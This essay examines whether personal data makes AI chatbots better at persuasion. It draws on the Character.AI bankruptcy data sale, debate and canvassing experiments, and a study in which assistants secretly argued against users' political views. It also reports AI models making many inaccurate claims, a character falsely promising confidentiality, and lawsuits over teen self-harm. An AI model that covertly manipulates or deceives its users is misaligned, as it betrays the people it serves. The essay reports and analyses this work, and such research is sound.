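Users don't always choose who receives their data. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, went into bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general claim the company held sensitive chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had treated the characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a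 character posing as a therapist promised testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company had tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors. The company says user data will move with the platform, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

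The bid comes to about $1.50 per account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. A buyer who thought these conversations were the key to manipulating millions of people would presumably have offered more. But the price is weak evidence, because lawsuits, a hurried sale and the fight over privacy would all have lowered it.

Intimate data can also mislead. Much of what people type on Character.AI is role-play, and a model that takes it literally will learn about a fictional character instead of the user. Even in sincere conversations, people make the same mistakes about themselves that they make in questionnaires. Campaigns and advertisers that want to persuade someone usually can't get the data another company holds.

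### From prediction to influence

Models sometimes predict people better than people predict themselves, but not always. A simple correction is more accurate than students' own forecasts of when they will finish a thesis, but Dutch survey answers that included people's own plans predicted births better than detailed government records did.

However, the argument does not depend on that claim. A salesperson can be very bad at predicting how a customer's life will go and still know which remark will close the sale.

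A digital twin, a language model that imitates a particular person, would be the most direct way to get from predicting someone to influencing them. A campaign could try a hundred messages on a voter's twin, then send the voter the one that worked best. But today's twins capture little about how individuals differ from the average, so the campaign would mostly find the message that works best in general, which doesn't require a separate twin for each voter.

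Wrong guesses about a person can also make an appeal less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Appeals matched to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Someone who receives an appeal to a faith they don't hold may conclude that it is meant for somebody else.

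### Personal data in debates with GPT-4

People most often cite the experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personal data can make persuasion more effective. They recruited 900 people for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued one side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

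The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −16% | No |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | No |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | Yes |

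An 81% increase in odds means that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81), excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This comparison changes both the debater and the data, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it.

The original paper reported that this difference was also significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected increase in odds from giving GPT-4 personal data is 49%, with an uncertainty range of −3% to +128%. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The personal data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

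The debates leave some doubt about how GPT-4 used the data. The measurable style of its arguments, including how analytical they were and which pronouns they used, was much the same whether or not it had the data. People given the same six facts gained no detectable advantage from them.

### Personalization compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that the argument depends on in a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

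The researchers personalized the models in three ways. They put each participant's initial rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. They also trained models on conversations paired with this kind of information and nine demographic and political facts. The third method was a scoring model that used all of this to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.43 points.

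| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
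| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the gain from personal information was about a twentieth of that. The number of factual claims a model made mattered far more, accounting for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so one or two more would roughly match the gain from knowing the person's politics.

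The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. But a listener who changes their mind because of a flood of claims, more than a third of them wrong, has not properly weighed the evidence. By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, whether that is manipulation depends partly on whether anyone misrepresented the facts on purpose.

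These experiments could understate the value of personal knowledge because participants told even the models without personal data what they thought, and those models could answer their objections. This kind of personalization needs no stored data, and it may be part of the advantage of a conversation over a written message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes conversations in which GPT-4 addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs. The beliefs weakened by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. An AI that could learn everything it needed within ten minutes would be worrying, but that worry would not depend on the AI having years of data on likes and purchases.

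The survey also argues that asking which kinds of personalization work, and how much they add, is more useful than asking whether personalization works. A system that can personalize can always use a general message instead, so at its best it does no worse than the general message. That is right in theory, for the same reason that the value of perfect targeting is never negative. But real systems sometimes personalize when a general message would work better, as the mismatched donation appeals show.

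Better data might still change the result. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that many studies with weak results used demographic data, and suggests that personality traits or moral values would work better. This is plausible, and few experiments have tested it in conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized its messages. But the models in the 2025 experiments could read each participant's explanation of their view on the issue, which ought to be more useful than a personality score.

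### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI models have meanwhile become very good at general persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The human persuaders also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

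| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards but still lost. No human persuader did better than the AI's average.

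In a separate test, people who had talked to an AI or a canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it only tied with the coached debaters. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This counts somewhat against the idea that the way to persuade people is to find what moves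 each of them individually.

When the researchers surveyed participants in the opinion studies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to a conversation and received money for it. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for something else. They built an assistant with web search and other common features and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from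 the government to everyone. The assistants were to raise the subject only when it fit the conversation, for instance when the user was discussing jobs.

At the end, the researchers gave some of the people whose assistants had behaved normally a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. In a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

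The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the covert remarks could have been weeks old. In the British experiments, most of this kind of effect disappeared within months. Still, even among people for whom the assistant had an opportunity to make a covert remark in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

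Part of the explanation is that the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, and 40% of participants never encountered it. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about the policy in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

This experiment includes an unusually direct test of whether predicting people's behavior reveals how to persuade them. The researchers replayed each participant's first four weeks of conversations to forecast how often the assistant would find an opening for persuasion. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. But the assistant shifted the top third's opinions no further than the bottom third's, so the forecasts predicted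 behavior well without identifying who was more susceptible to persuasion.

Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant pushed harder would probably influence users more but also lose more customers.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, which seems right for quiet persuasion on a single political issue. But they acknowledge that they deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Even a shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

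### What the experiments could miss

An average can hide a few very susceptible people. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, which could mean that it moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved one person in 100 by 43 points and nobody else. In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was fairly similar across age, political and psychological groups, but the phone company's records suggest that most of the differences in how people respond do not show up when people are grouped this way.

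Even large trials could miss people with a rare susceptibility. If one person in 10,000 were extremely easy to manipulate, a trial with 3,160 people would have a 73% chance of including none of them, while a service with 100 million users would have about 10,000. Adults who volunteer for survey panels are also probably less vulnerable than the people we should worry about most. Character.AI has settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. These cases were not about a system carrying out a plan to persuade, and a settlement does not establish what caused a death, but they suggest that the worst harm may fall on people whom no experiment would enroll.

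A manipulator would still have to find these people, and when they are one in 10,000, most of the people a model flags will be the wrong ones. This is a problem for a hospital or a phone company, which spends money on each false alarm, but much less of a problem for a scammer whose chatbot can contact everyone for almost nothing and keep talking to whoever responds.

That points to another weakness in the case against the forecast. A system can learn by trial and error what works on someone without any explicit model of them. The scoring model in the 2025 experiments learned in roughly this way. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model.

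That system learned what works on people in general, but a system could also experiment on one person. In the earlier example of a phone customer who had ten weeks with offers and ten without, the typical error in the estimated effect was 21 percentage points. An app that tried one of two approaches on the same person ten times a day would have 3,650 trials after a year, and with the same response rates the typical error would fall to about 1.6 points. The trials would show quite precisely which approach worked better on that person, but not why.

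Trial and error only works where the system can measure the result. An app can immediately record whether someone clicked, bought something or kept talking, but not how they voted. People also change, and the phone company's customers responded less as they received more offers. The danger therefore seems greatest for spending and time on the app, and smaller for political beliefs. No experiment has tested this over a year on individual chatbot users.

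The effect of long relationships has barely been tested. The British experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends and doctors can be unusually persuasive because people already know and trust them. Velez and colleagues' participants had used their assistant for twelve weeks by the end of the study, but as a tool rather than a companion.

The five-day trial of relationship advice looked more closely at whether people are affected by an AI having information about them, and most of its results were null. Participants could tell that the personalized models had information about them, but they felt no closer to these models than to the one without personal data and accepted no more impossible suggestions from them. After the first session they were less inclined to follow a personalized model's advice, though this gap narrowed over the week. The model with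 memory may have made people more willing to accept plausible suggestions, but the effect was small and came from an unplanned analysis.

Trusting a chatbot more does not necessarily make people more easily influenced by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave. These findings may not apply to long relationships, since five days with a research chatbot is very different from three years with a character someone loves.

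Finally, one can accept most of the evidence against personal levers and still argue that an AI that persuades better than world champion debaters is dangerous, even if it treats everyone alike. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI could do this in thousands of conversations at once, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say that this could concentrate power in whoever has access to the best systems, or in the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that it could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, if such persuasion became cheap and widely available.

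The main limit on such a system is getting people to talk to it about the subject. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting. Personal data might be more useful for starting a conversation than for the argument itself, since someone who knows what a person is worried about today knows how to begin. The experiments mostly assigned people to their conversations, so they would not have measured that.

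### Safety policies and the law

Google's framework sets a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold concerns what a model can do and does not mention personal data, so a mediocre persuader with ten years of someone's private conversations would not obviously come closer to it. A system that ruined the lives of a few unusually vulnerable people would not obviously come closer either, because the harm must be large in scale.

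OpenAI, by contrast, announced in April 2025 that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most severe risks. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

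The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the fear of individual manipulation. Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only when these practices cause significant harm or are likely to. Significant harm to one person is enough, which is not the case under Google's threshold. The vulnerabilities Article 5 names are those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A lender that used chat logs to find people who were old and poor would therefore be closer to violating Article 5 than one that looked for people who were jealous or grieving.

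In the Character.AI bankruptcy, American officials have focused on the data. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the sale of user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 48-page contract form for bidders included none of them, leaving the court to add any protections when it approves the sale.
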